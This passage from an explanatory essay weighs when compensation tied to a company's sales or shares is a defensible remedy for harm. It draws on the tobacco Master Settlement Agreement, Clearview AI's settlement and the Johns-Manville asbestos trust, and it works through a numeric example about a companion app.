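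The companies also accepted permanent limits on marketing. The *Master Settlement Agreement* (California Attorney General's office copy) includes a court order that bans them from targeting young people, using cartoons in advertising, paying to place cigarettes in films and selling clothing with cigarette brand names. A change in anyone's finances is not a reason to modify the order, and the main limits cannot change without the state's consent. So even a state that wanted the money could not lose these protections just because the industry was struggling.

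### When growth-linked recovery is defensible

The case for linking payment to sales is strongest when the harm grows with sales. Each cigarette does some damage, so a charge on each cigarette rises and falls with the damage. Schaack makes a similar argument for Clearview, because a larger business means more searches of people's faces.

Suppose a companion app causes 50 cents of harm a year to each of its 20 million users, or $10 million in all. If the company has to pay 50 cents per user, its payments match the harm, and both double if it reaches 40 million users. The charge gives the company a reason not to expand unless the new users are worth more to it than the harm they suffer. If the charge is only 10 cents, the same expansion adds $10 million of harm and $2 million of compensation, so growth would leave the victims as a group $8 million a year worse off even though total compensation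 rose.

When a remedy depends on the offender's future business, the money needs to go to the people harmed by that business. The tobacco settlement paid states for cigarettes that damaged the health of people who had not yet started smoking in 1998. This was easier to defend than Clearview's one-time payment because the tobacco payments continue and the states can spend them on future patients. Someone whose photograph entered Clearview's database after its settlement might have been searched many times without receiving anything.

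Shares track harm less closely than a charge on sales does. A company's value can rise because interest rates fall or because it dismisses half its staff. Revenue follows use more closely, and Schaack notes that the tobacco companies' revenue was also much easier to predict than Clearview's. She objects to yearly payments in a case like Clearview's because of the cost of repeatedly sending small sums to tens of thousands of people. The tobacco payments avoid that cost because they go to a few dozen governments.

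Tying victims' compensation to the company's growth can also be defensible when the harm has stopped. Johns-Manville had given up asbestos by the time its trust owned most of the company, so victims could benefit from its sales of insulation and roofing without anyone else being exposed to the fibers. The customers who lost $10 each to a faulty app would be in a similar position if the company had fixed the fault. For them the link isn't morally objectionable, but it adds risk and doesn't help match the payment to the harm. The only good reason to accept it is that the company has nothing better to offer, and then it makes sense to sell the stake as soon as someone will pay a fair price.

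A deal is hardest to defend when the company is still doing harm, pays its victims once and accepts no limits on its conduct. The Clearview deal came close to this, though the ACLU settlement had already restricted some of the company's business. Hamilton noted that the deal did not seem to waive claims under laws passed later, and that Clearview had extended its opt-out program to states such as California and Virginia when new privacy laws required it.

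Those laws reduce the value of Clearview's database, and therefore of any stake in the company. The legislators who passed them had no such stake to protect. A state that both regulates an industry and collects money from its sales has a harder choice, as the tobacco settlement showed. If AI companies ever pay for continuing harm through a charge on their sales, a separate fund could hold the money so that the officials who write the rules don't rely on it to balance their budgets.
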